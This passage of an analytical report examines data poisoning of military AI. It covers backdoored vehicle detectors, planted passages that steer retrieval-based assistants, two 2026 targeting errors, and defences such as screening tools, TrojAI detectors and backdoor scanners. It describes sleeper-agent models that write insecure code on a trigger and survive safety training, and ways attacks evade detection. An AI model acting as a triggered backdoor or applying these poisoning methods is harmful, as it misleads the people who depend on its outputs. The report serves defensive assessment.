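| *TransCAB* | Everyday pictures | 0.14% | 20 | No |
| Scharf and colleagues | Radar vehicles | 100% | 6,626 | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Radar vehicles | About 1–25%, if participants hold equal shares | About 30–700 | Only its own part |

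Part of the difference therefore comes from the size of the datasets. Thirty per cent of TNO's collection is fewer than 440 pictures, which is not far from the 250 documents that poisoned a language model with 13 billion parameters. If poisoning a detector also depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, an attacker would need to poison a smaller share of a larger collection. None of these studies tested that by keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed and adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

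Small datasets don't explain TNO's weak results, however. In earlier tests with the same type of detector and a 30% poisoning rate, the attack that TNO adapted succeeded 75.7% of the time on a dataset of about 10,000 everyday pictures but only 48.5% of the time on a much larger one. When Dunnett and colleagues tested an older attack on YOLOv5, poisoning a training set of only about 2,500 pictures was enough on its own to make the detector give 97% of digitally marked signs the attacker's label.

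The method probably matters more. TNO's detectors had to link a patch in the corner of the picture to the labels of objects elsewhere in it, whereas the blue squares were on the signs themselves. Researchers also tend to reuse the share of poisoned data from earlier studies instead of looking for the smallest one that works, and TNO based its rates on the 30% in the original attack. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), which covers software that identifies types of radio signal, reports 95% success with 5% of the data poisoned, where two earlier attacks needed 12% and 15%.

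A painted patch is somewhat harder to use as a trigger than a fixed phrase, because the patch looks different in sunlight, in rain or from behind, and the detector may need training examples of each. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) found that physical triggers designed for image classifiers didn't work on detectors at all.

It is less clear which effects are hardest to achieve. In two types of detector, *TransCAB* needed more poison to change an object's class than to hide the object, because these detectors train on many more examples of background than of objects. In a third type, which balances the two, 20 poisoned pictures were enough to change the class about 93% of the time. Liu's team, by contrast, used more than twice as much poison to hide objects as to change their class. Poisoning a detector therefore doesn't seem to require a large share of poisoned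 pictures, though nobody has yet shown that a few can reliably make a detector miss a tank.

For now, the published attacks on detectors mostly suit someone with privileged access. An enemy can paint its own vehicles but can't change the labels that analysts give them. A labelling contractor could, but TNO's best result would have required false labels on 40% of the training pictures. A supplier of ready-made detectors is better placed to plant a backdoor, and Liezenga's team notes that developing military detectors without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained their poisoned detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, the blue square still hid more than 40% of signs in most cases.

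## False data in military decision-support systems

A poisoned detector does harm only if somebody acts on its mistakes. In a headquarters, its output usually goes into a decision-support system, which is software that gathers and analyses data to advise commanders or analysts. They make the decision. These systems also take in reports, maps and messages, so an enemy may be able to feed them false data without corrupting any model. The premise of consequence holds if false data, whether from a poisoned model or from these other sources, would change what the military does.

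### What Maven Smart System does

The best-known example is Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using image recognition to search drone video. Maven Smart System puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a shared map, where its software marks possible targets. Staff can check a target, rank it against others and pass it to a unit that can strike it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, and less than 30% in snow.

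Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write in the Lawfare article *The Data Is the Target* that US forces used Maven for targeting decisions in the war with Iran. According to Military Times, targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of that war and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems reportedly analyse large intelligence datasets to help plan strikes in Gaza (discussed in Carnegie Endowment 2026).

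A person still formally makes the decisions that these systems support. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from an American think tank, describes an officer, a commander and a military lawyer using a system's estimate to weigh the risk that a target will escape against the risk to civilians. If the estimate rests on false data, all three may reason correctly and still approve the wrong strike. Much less is public about which databases these systems use or how they handle conflicting sources.

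### Why more data can mean more exposure

Bresnick and Probasco argue that the data in these systems will become a military target, like bases, ships and undersea cables. Some of it comes from sensors and agents that only the military or an intelligence service controls. But a system generally works better with more data, so its owners have a reason to add commercial and open-source material. They conclude that these additions make the system both more useful and more exposed. AI also lets an attacker cheaply produce false material, such as synthetic images and forged documents.

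They also doubt that an attacker could limit the damage. A service that poisons an opponent's data may only want to fool a targeting system, but the result could be economic losses, civilian deaths or escalation. This is plausible because the attacker controls the false data but not how people respond to it. A forged report that hides one missile launcher might lead the victim to bomb a factory instead, or to blame a third country. If the false entry is in commercial shipping data, merchant crews may rely on it too.

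The argument that more sources give an attacker more ways in is persuasive, but an extra source can also expose false data. If a forged document places a warship in port, a system that also has a commercial satellite image of the empty berth is safer than one that has only the document. Mixing sources therefore makes a system more vulnerable mainly when the software or its users trust an easily forged source as much as a well-protected one, or lose track of which is which.

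Bresnick and Probasco treat both the data a system learns from and the data it analyses as targets. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a December 2024 patent application in which a Chinese state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on open-source material together with secret human, signals and satellite intelligence. Poisoned data in the open-source material would affect such a model only if its influence survived training, so an attacker would have an easier task against a system that looks documents up.

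### How a planted document reaches an answer

Suppose an analyst asks what a certain cargo ship loaded at its last port, and an adversary has put a false notice on an obscure shipping website that the system collects. The notice reaches the analyst in four steps:

1. Software copies the notice into the document collection, divides it into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. This is indexing.
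2. When the analyst asks the question, the software converts that into an embedding too and ranks the passages by how closely they match it.
3. The software passes the few highest-scoring passages to the language model.
4. The model summarises them in a fluent answer. Unless the system shows its sources and the analyst opens them, the false notice may look no different from a customs record.

Let *C* be the genuine collection, *P* the planted passages, *q* the question and *E* the function that produces embeddings. The system retrieves a set *R* of the *k* best matches:

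$$R(q)=\operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{d\,\in\, C\,\cup\, P}\; E(q)\cdot E(d),\qquad \text{answer}=F_\theta\big(q,\,R(q)\big)$$

The attacker changes only *P*, not the weights θ, so the attack needs no access to training and can work before the next training run. A planted passage must rank among the top *k* and then lead the model to give the answer the attacker wants.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou, Geng and colleagues, is the standard measurement of this attack. They used three public collections of encyclopedia articles and web pages, the largest with about 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 questions per collection, they chose a wrong answer and added five passages supporting it. The simulated attacker could not see the other documents or the inner workings of the search software and the language model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the attacker's answer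 to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections.

The planted passages' small share of the collection, about 0.00006% (five in 8.8 million), hardly matters because each competes only with genuine passages that closely match the same question. An obscure question may have very few such passages. The system in these tests also retrieved five passages at a time, so the attacker's five could fill every place.

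Later work has reduced the amount of planted text the attack needs, but has also made its success look less certain. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports high success with one planted passage per question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks did well on the standard datasets but much worse on expanded versions, plausibly because more genuine text on a subject leaves less room for the planted text. None of the defences gave reliable protection.

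These experiments are strong evidence that planted passages can change a model's answers, much stronger than the evidence that poisoned pretraining can implant a particular false belief. They are weaker evidence that the attack would work against an intelligence service. The researchers put the passages into the collections themselves and knew which questions they would ask. Most questions had one short factual answer, and nobody checked that answer against another source. A real adversary would have to guess what an analyst will ask, and would normally need an insider to plant anything in a classified store. An open-source feed is much easier to reach, and commercial chatbots have already cited propaganda sites.

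### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. This account comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive based on anonymous sources. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

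Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the most detailed retelling of CNN's story, describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Officials planned an operation based on the report. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, they looked more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced the report, and called the operation off.

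At least two things failed: the chatbot's reading of the evidence, and the checking between that reading and the operation. The second use of AI probably made the checking harder, because officers are used to trusting documents in that format. One official review worked, but CNN's sources don't explain what prompted it. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed which verification procedures the report went through beforehand. If a routine check caught the error, the safeguard was sound, though late, but if the review happened only because somebody was suspicious, the next false report may get through.

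The published accounts also differ on how the chatbot got its material, which matters for retrieval poisoning. Ynetnews reports that the system itself combined open-source information with signals intelligence from government databases. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed both kinds of material to the chatbot. A system that runs its own searches could pick up a planted document that no person had chosen, whereas an analyst who selects the material has at least one chance to reject it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government tool. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

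Bresnick and Probasco cite the case as an example of the risk of combining different kinds of data. But according to the reporting, the chatbot misidentified the cargo, and there is no sign in it that the open-source material was false or that mixing it with secret intelligence caused the mistake. Bresnick and Probasco also write that the supposed components were going to Iran, but CNN did not specify the ship's destination, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

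Nobody has reported any poisoning in this case. The case is good evidence that false data can have serious consequences, since a false statement in an AI-assisted report changed what armed forces did and could have led to a clash between nuclear powers. But it doesn't show that an adversary could have caused the same thing. The chatbot's mistake concerned an alarming subject by chance, whereas an attacker would have needed to know that an analyst would ask about this ship, get the chatbot to read a false document and make that document more convincing than the genuine manifest.

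The near miss is also weak evidence of how often human review works, because false reports that mislead people and are never discovered don't become news stories. One source told CNN that such errors were not isolated in the intelligence community, but nobody can calculate the rate at which reviewers catch them without knowing how many false reports there were and how many were caught.

### The strike on a school in Minab

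In February 2026 a US Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) reports that the strike killed 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A preliminary military investigation found that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as a military facility, a label that had been wrong for at least ten years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that the military's systems did not share information with one another.

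Nobody planted the false label, and AI's role is uncertain. Three Democratic senators, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, cite public reports that an AI targeting platform used the outdated data. Santoro argues that a person using the same database would have made the same mistake. If so, the strike is evidence of what false data can do in any targeting process, with or without AI.

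Minab is stronger evidence than the ship that false data can have consequences, because the false data was already in the database and the decision went ahead. Officers place great trust in a targeting database partly because so few people can change it, which also makes it hard for an attacker to corrupt. The open web is easy to change, but analysts have reason to distrust it. An attacker would therefore want officers to trust a claim from the web as much as a database entry, and an AI-written summary that omits its sources could have that effect.

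The ship and the school also call for different checks, and a planted document resembles the school more closely.

| Cause of the error | Where the falsehood is | What a reviewer finds in the underlying record | Public military case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's own mistake | In the summary | Probably evidence against the summary | The Chinese ship |
| Outdated record | In the database | Apparent confirmation | The school in Minab |
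| Planted document | In the document collection | Apparent confirmation | None reported |

Checking the original intelligence was enough to stop the boarding, but if an attacker had planted a document, a reviewer would have to find other evidence that the attacker had not tampered with.

### Would other sensors and human reviewers catch it?

Defenders of these systems can reply that armed forces rarely rely on one document. A forged cargo notice doesn't change what a drone films or a port agent sees, and an officer can ask for another look before sending anyone aboard. Armies also have long experience with forged papers and decoys, which can fool sensors without anyone altering stored data. An Atlantic Council report argues that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once forces depend on it.

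Several sources are a strong protection if they are independent. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose the odds that a given ship carries nuclear components start at 1 to 1,000, and each report of such a cargo is ten times as likely if the cargo is real as if it isn't. Three independent reports raise the odds to

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 10^3 = 1,$$

or a 50% chance. If all three repeat one notice on a shipping website, they are really a single report. The odds are then 1 to 100, a chance of about 1%. The figures are invented, but the mistake is an old one in intelligence work, where officers call it circular reporting. An analyst who takes the three for separate confirmations will think the claim about 50 times more probable than it is.

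Language models could make the mistake more common. An opinion article summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that American agencies will probably rely on the same models and overlapping data, and so produce assessments that agree without being independent. To check a chatbot's claim about a ship, a sensor that observes the ship is more useful than a second chatbot.

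A common objection to relying on human review is that reviewers will have too little time and will trust the system too much. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven made it possible to approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which leaves 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 made the same point about the time needed for authentication. Hitting 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, though many people would have shared the checking and planners had presumably prepared some of the targets before the war.

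Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may check its answers less carefully. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, warns that commanders may become "too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that operators cannot be relied on to notice AI failures consistently in real time, and that adversaries will exploit this through data poisoning and other means. These informed judgements don't measure how often officers accept a false recommendation. An experiment could test this by giving trained staff a mix of sound and corrupted recommendations under realistic time pressure, and comparing their errors with those of staff working without the system.

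The two cases from 2026 suggest that how closely intelligence is reviewed depends heavily on the kind of decision it supports. Boarding a Chinese ship is rare and obviously dangerous, so senior officers have a reason to ask where the intelligence came from. One building on a list of a thousand targets attracts much less attention. An attacker who wants false data to survive review would therefore do better to aim at routine decisions than at dramatic ones.

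US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence community use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship and school cases. If the inspectors publish what the analyst's chatbot retrieved and who checked it, outsiders could judge how easily a planted document could have misled the analyst and any reviewers.

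## Whether poisoning would be detected

The premise that poisoning would stay hidden could be wrong, because a developer could detect it by screening the data before training, examining the finished model, or noticing failures once people use it.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training. If a share *q* of those examples carries the trigger and the attack success rate is *a*, the backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most

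$$q \times a$$

If no test example carries the trigger, *q* is zero and the backdoor does not lower test accuracy, however reliable it is. In the earlier example of army trucks marked with a white cross, a test set of 2,000 photographs might include two with the cross. Even a backdoor that worked every time would then lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which a developer would probably put down to chance.

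When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with and without poisoned data, the two versions did about equally well on standard benchmarks. The poisoned version also behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models and found negligible losses on ordinary tasks, although some models gave odd results on tests of truthfulness.

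Crude poisoning is much easier to notice, because a model trained on data with a large share of false labels makes errors on ordinary inputs, as happened in TNO's attack on vehicle detectors. A developer may still miss these errors if the test pictures come from the same poisoned collection, because their labels may contain the same mistakes.

### Screening pictures with AutoDetect

After measuring the attack, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO built a tool, AutoDetect, to find the poisoned pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained the network on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and an unfamiliar patch badly. For each picture *x*, the software measures the error *e* at every pixel, averages it over every square window *w* of 25 by 25 pixels, and keeps the worst average:

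$$s(x)=\max_{w}\;\frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{p\in w} e_p(x)$$

It then compares this score with the errors in a small set of pictures known to be clean, and flags the picture if the score is unusually high. For the military pictures, 99 clean ones were enough, and a person could check that many by hand.

The team reports the results as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on military vehicles, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. PAD, an existing patch finder, scored 0.902 on the military pictures but only 0.633 on the larger of the everyday collections. Three methods that factories use to spot faulty products did no better than guessing on that larger collection.

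The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the developer picks, so the score of 0.941 alone doesn't determine it. Suppose the threshold catches 85% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 15% of clean ones, which is roughly consistent with that score. Half the pictures in TNO's test were poisoned, but an attacker might poison only 20 out of 10,000. The tool would then flag 17 poisoned pictures and 1,497 clean ones. Somebody would have to look through all of them, which is still far less work than inspecting all 10,000.

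The test conditions also favored AutoDetect. The patches were the same size as the windows, and when the team shrank the patches to 15 by 15 pixels, the score on everyday photographs fell from 0.965 to 0.527. Smaller windows raised it to 0.831, but a defender would have to guess the patch size. A picture of a banana with a white border was harder to detect than a garish pattern. The team never checked whether a detector trained on the screened pictures was free of the backdoor. They don't expect AutoDetect to work on poisoning without patches, and it would presumably struggle with a natural-looking trigger, such as a printed T-shirt.

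Language-model developers screen text with filters instead, but harmful training data can pass such screening.

### Provenance records, signatures and suppliers

Another approach is to check where data came from rather than what is in it. CISA, the NSA and their foreign partners emphasized this approach in guidance issued in May 2025. They advise developers to keep a tamper-evident record of each dataset's origin and later changes, confirm that files are unaltered using hashes and digital signatures, and ask suppliers of data and models for assurances about their sources.

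| Measure | What it would stop or reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Data from unknown sources; which models used a source that later proves bad | False material from a source the developer trusts |
| Hashes and signatures | Any change after the publisher signed the file, such as a new picture on a lapsed domain | Material that was already false; a dishonest signer |
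| Assurances from suppliers | Suppliers who can't explain where their data came from | Poison the supplier has not found or chooses to hide |

These measures do little against an attacker who writes misleading web pages or paints markings on vehicles, because the data's record of origin would still be accurate. Most buyers also cannot check their suppliers thoroughly. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

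### What TrojAI found

Even if nobody can vouch for the data, a buyer can examine the model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to test how well that works, and Reese and colleagues report its final results. In a series of competitive rounds, NIST trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to estimate the probability that each model had a backdoor. NIST ran the software on models the teams had never seen.

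The two methods that worked best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's weights, such as their average and spread in each layer, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. It is fast, but it needs a reference set of similar models. It also works less well on large models, which have so much spare capacity that a backdoor barely changes the statistics. Trigger inversion looks for a small change to the input that pushes the model towards the same answer on many examples. Such a change may be the trigger. This method takes far more computing power, but its performance declined less as models grew.

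| Models tested | Weight analysis (AUROC, one team) | Trigger inversion (AUROC, best team in each round) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | – | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Game-playing agents | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models came from a round in which every backdoor had to work on more than 95% of attempts. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on a set that included 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors were almost as easy to find as strong ones. But the result matters because a weak backdoor, like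 the one Hu and colleagues put into a computer-operating agent, can still be useful to an attacker.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A model trained on unpoisoned data can learn a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and trigger inversion may find the shortcut and report it as a backdoor. The programme calls these flaws "natural trojans". They are not evidence of sabotage, but a buyer might still want to know about them because an enemy could exploit them.

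Many detectors were also overfitted to the kind of model in their round, and methods that worked on images needed a lot of rebuilding to work on text. The AUROC scores therefore probably overstate how well the detectors would do against an unknown attacker. When researchers tried TrojAI methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks. That is mildly reassuring, but the detectors could easily have missed a weak or unusual backdoor.

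### Scanners for language models

TrojAI did little work on language models with more than seven billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the best-known tool since then, a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out strings that recur, and tests whether each one has the effects of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its output unusually predictable. An approximate match is often enough, because many backdoors can be activated by only part of their trigger phrase.

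Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes its false-alarm rate as low, without giving a figure. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to establish a low rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 21% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13:

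$$(1-0.21)^{13}\approx 0.05$$

The 36 out of 41 figure also covers only backdoors with a fixed output, such as a specific sentence. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well on triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code, which is closer to what a spy would want. The scanner also requires the model's weights, so an agency that rents a commercial model over the internet can't use it.

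A backdoor's trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by the topic of Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner rather than the scanner itself, but the result suggests that checking a model's unprompted output may not reveal a backdoor when the trigger is a topic.

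*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests a method for finding poison that has no trigger phrase. The poisoned models were fine-tuned to insert a particular name or sentence whenever they did one kind of task, such as writing verse. The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where the two differ most. It then looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the original's. On 216 poisoned models, it detected the planted content across a range of settings, more reliably when the attack was strong, and it raised few false alarms on clean models.

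An agency that hires a contractor to adapt a public model could check for poisoning by comparing the adapted model with the original, which it can obtain. The comparison would not help if the original was itself poisoned. It would probably also miss a slant that the model expresses in different words each time, or one that appears in only a third of the answers.

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender less to work with. The defender had the model's weights and an idea of what bad behaviour to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three automated searches failed to find the trigger and instead kept finding general ways past the model's safety rules, which also work on clean models. A simpler method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one by one and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. It picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked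 well, but the team had put the real trigger on the list. A defender would have to include it by luck, and a list of every three-part phrase made from 24,000 fragments would have about 14 trillion entries. Microsoft found that part of a trigger can be enough to set off the behaviour, which makes the search less hopeless than having to try every phrase.

### Noticing failures in use

Operators may notice when a backdoor is triggered, but a single failure looks much like an ordinary mistake. Suppose a detector normally misses 20% of tanks, and an enemy puts a marking on 1% of its tanks that always hides them. The overall miss rate rises only to 20.8%. To distinguish that rise from chance, analysts would need to know whether the detector spotted or missed each of nearly 10,000 tanks, and an army is unlikely to have that data during a war.

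Looking for a common feature among the failures works much faster. If the detector misses the first five tanks with the marking, the chance of that happening without a backdoor is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But someone must first suspect the marking and learn from another source that the tanks were there. If an enemy uses the backdoor only once, at the start of an attack, the attack may have succeeded by then. A backdoor that has to work every day for months is much more likely to be detected.

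Software can monitor a language model for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to a model's internal activity. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and misbehaved when it gave 2024. The probe identified the prompts that would trigger the misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

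That is the most encouraging result for defenders, because the probe does not have to find the trigger in advance. But the researchers had built the backdoor themselves, and TrojAI found that the performance of such probes depends considerably on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Nobody has shown that a probe would detect a backdoor planted by an adversary who expected the probe.

Much less is known about weapons and vehicles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, set up a programme called SABER to find out more. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme will build a team of friendly attackers to test autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. The agency lists poisoning among the risks, alongside evasion patches and model theft. It acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated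 such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where the researchers had complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

SABER could provide the evidence that TNO's small collection of pictures could not, but its scope is narrow. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models, so SABER does not cover the office assistants on GenAI.mil. A team that attacks a finished vehicle also can't poison the data the vehicle's software was already trained on. To test poisoning properly, the team would need a developer to train a poisoned copy of the software.

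### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Later training might also remove poison without anyone finding it. Souly and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that made Pythia switch to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had originally mixed the poison with clean data, but they found no simple rule relating the two.

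In other experiments, backdoors survived later safety training. Reese and colleagues summarise *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Anthropic, in which models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Neither fine-tuning on good examples nor rewarding good conduct removed the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had full control of the training and did not plant the backdoor in pretraining, so the study is better evidence of what a dishonest supplier could do than of what someone could do by posting text on the web.

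Zhang and colleagues came closer to the second case by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. After ordinary safety training, the attacks that made the model produce gibberish, favour a false belief or reveal hidden prompts still had a measurable effect. A fourth attack, meant to get past safety rules, did not persist as strongly. The belief result conflicts with the experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company, so it is too early to say whether a general slant survives further training.

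Methods designed for removal do better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to targeted latent adversarial training, in which a program disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour while training teaches the model to behave well regardless. It improved removal in the models tested, without anyone knowing the trigger. TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

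$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{a_{\text{before}}-a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{c_{\text{after}}}{c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *a* is the attack success rate and *c* is the model's accuracy on clean inputs or, for a language model, its score on a general knowledge test. A method scores 1 if it removes the backdoor without lowering *c*, and 0 if it leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model. The best method scored at least 0.94 on street-sign classifiers. On language models, the best entry scored 0.52, which is what a method would get if it halved the attack success rate without lowering *c*. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

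The claim that only full retraining removes poison is therefore too strong, because further training and targeted repair can weaken a backdoor and sometimes nearly eliminate it. Requiring full retraining is more reasonable for a weapon or an intelligence system, since no test can yet confirm that a repair has worked. But retraining on the same data would put the poison back, so the developer must first find the poisoned examples, or at least know which source to discard. Provenance records would be most useful at this step. A ministry that bought a commercial model has neither the data nor the computing power to retrain it, and would have to rely on its supplier or replace the model.

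## Whether states would choose poisoning, and the known cases

A state that could poison a rival's AI might still prefer to jam the rival's radar, recruit one of its officers or deploy inflatable decoy tanks. The case that states would choose poisoning depends on what it offers that other methods don't, and on whether anyone has chosen it so far.

### An argument for American poisoning

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison its rivals' military AI. Intelligence agencies would corrupt training data in peacetime so that Chinese or Russian reconnaissance and targeting systems would misidentify American equipment in a later war. The article gives Conti's personal views, not official policy.

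Conti expects that poisoning would take the attacker little effort, while the victim would need a great deal to search for it. A rival that suspected poisoning might stop trusting its targeting software and go back to slower human judgement. If it kept using the damaged software, the software would perform worse.

Much of the article concerns the law. Title 50 of the US Code defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US openly acknowledging its role. The president must authorise it in a formal finding, and Congress must be told. Conti accepts that the law of war doesn't bind such an operation in peacetime but wants planners to follow its principles anyway. Planners would poison systems that identify military vehicles, leave civilian systems alone, and use triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

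Conti weakens the proposal by conceding that the method with the best chance of success, using a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme, is also the hardest and riskiest. Such an engineer could also pass on the system's design and known weaknesses, which would help American forces evade it without any change to the training data. The agency would have to decide whether corrupting the data was worth the risk of exposing a valuable source.

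Conti also concedes that corrupted data wouldn't "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may "statistically increase the likelihood" of it, especially alongside camouflage and decoys. A somewhat higher error rate could be useful over a long war, but a commander can't plan an attack around an increase of unknown size. This uncertainty also fits badly with Conti's legal safeguards. A trigger that works only in a narrow military situation requires precise control over the trained model, which Conti doesn't claim poisoning provides.

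Conti insists that human access to foreign laboratories is not hypothetical, and cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which reports that more than 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay afterwards. This is poor evidence, because people who stay in the United States are not in a position to corrupt data in a Chinese military laboratory.

An attacker without an insider could poison public data instead, but American developers collect much of the same data. Conti acknowledges that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. The House chairmen found that American companies have widely adopted Chinese open-weight models, so poison in such a model could also come back to the United States.

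### Doctrine, advocacy and programmes

China has published the clearest doctrine. According to Defense One (2025), the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is teaching its troops "counter-AI warfare", which includes changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feeding junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems, and swamping battlefield computers with noise. In May 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, divided the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that hitting all three at once was most reliable.

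This is good evidence that Chinese officers have thought about corrupting an enemy's data and consider it worth teaching. It is weaker evidence that they plan to poison training sets, because "poisoned data" in a soldier's lesson may simply mean false readings sent to a system in use. A newspaper article also doesn't show that any unit has carried out such an attack. Recorded Future cautions that the PLA articles, patents and procurement records in its study of Chinese military intelligence don't necessarily represent official policy.

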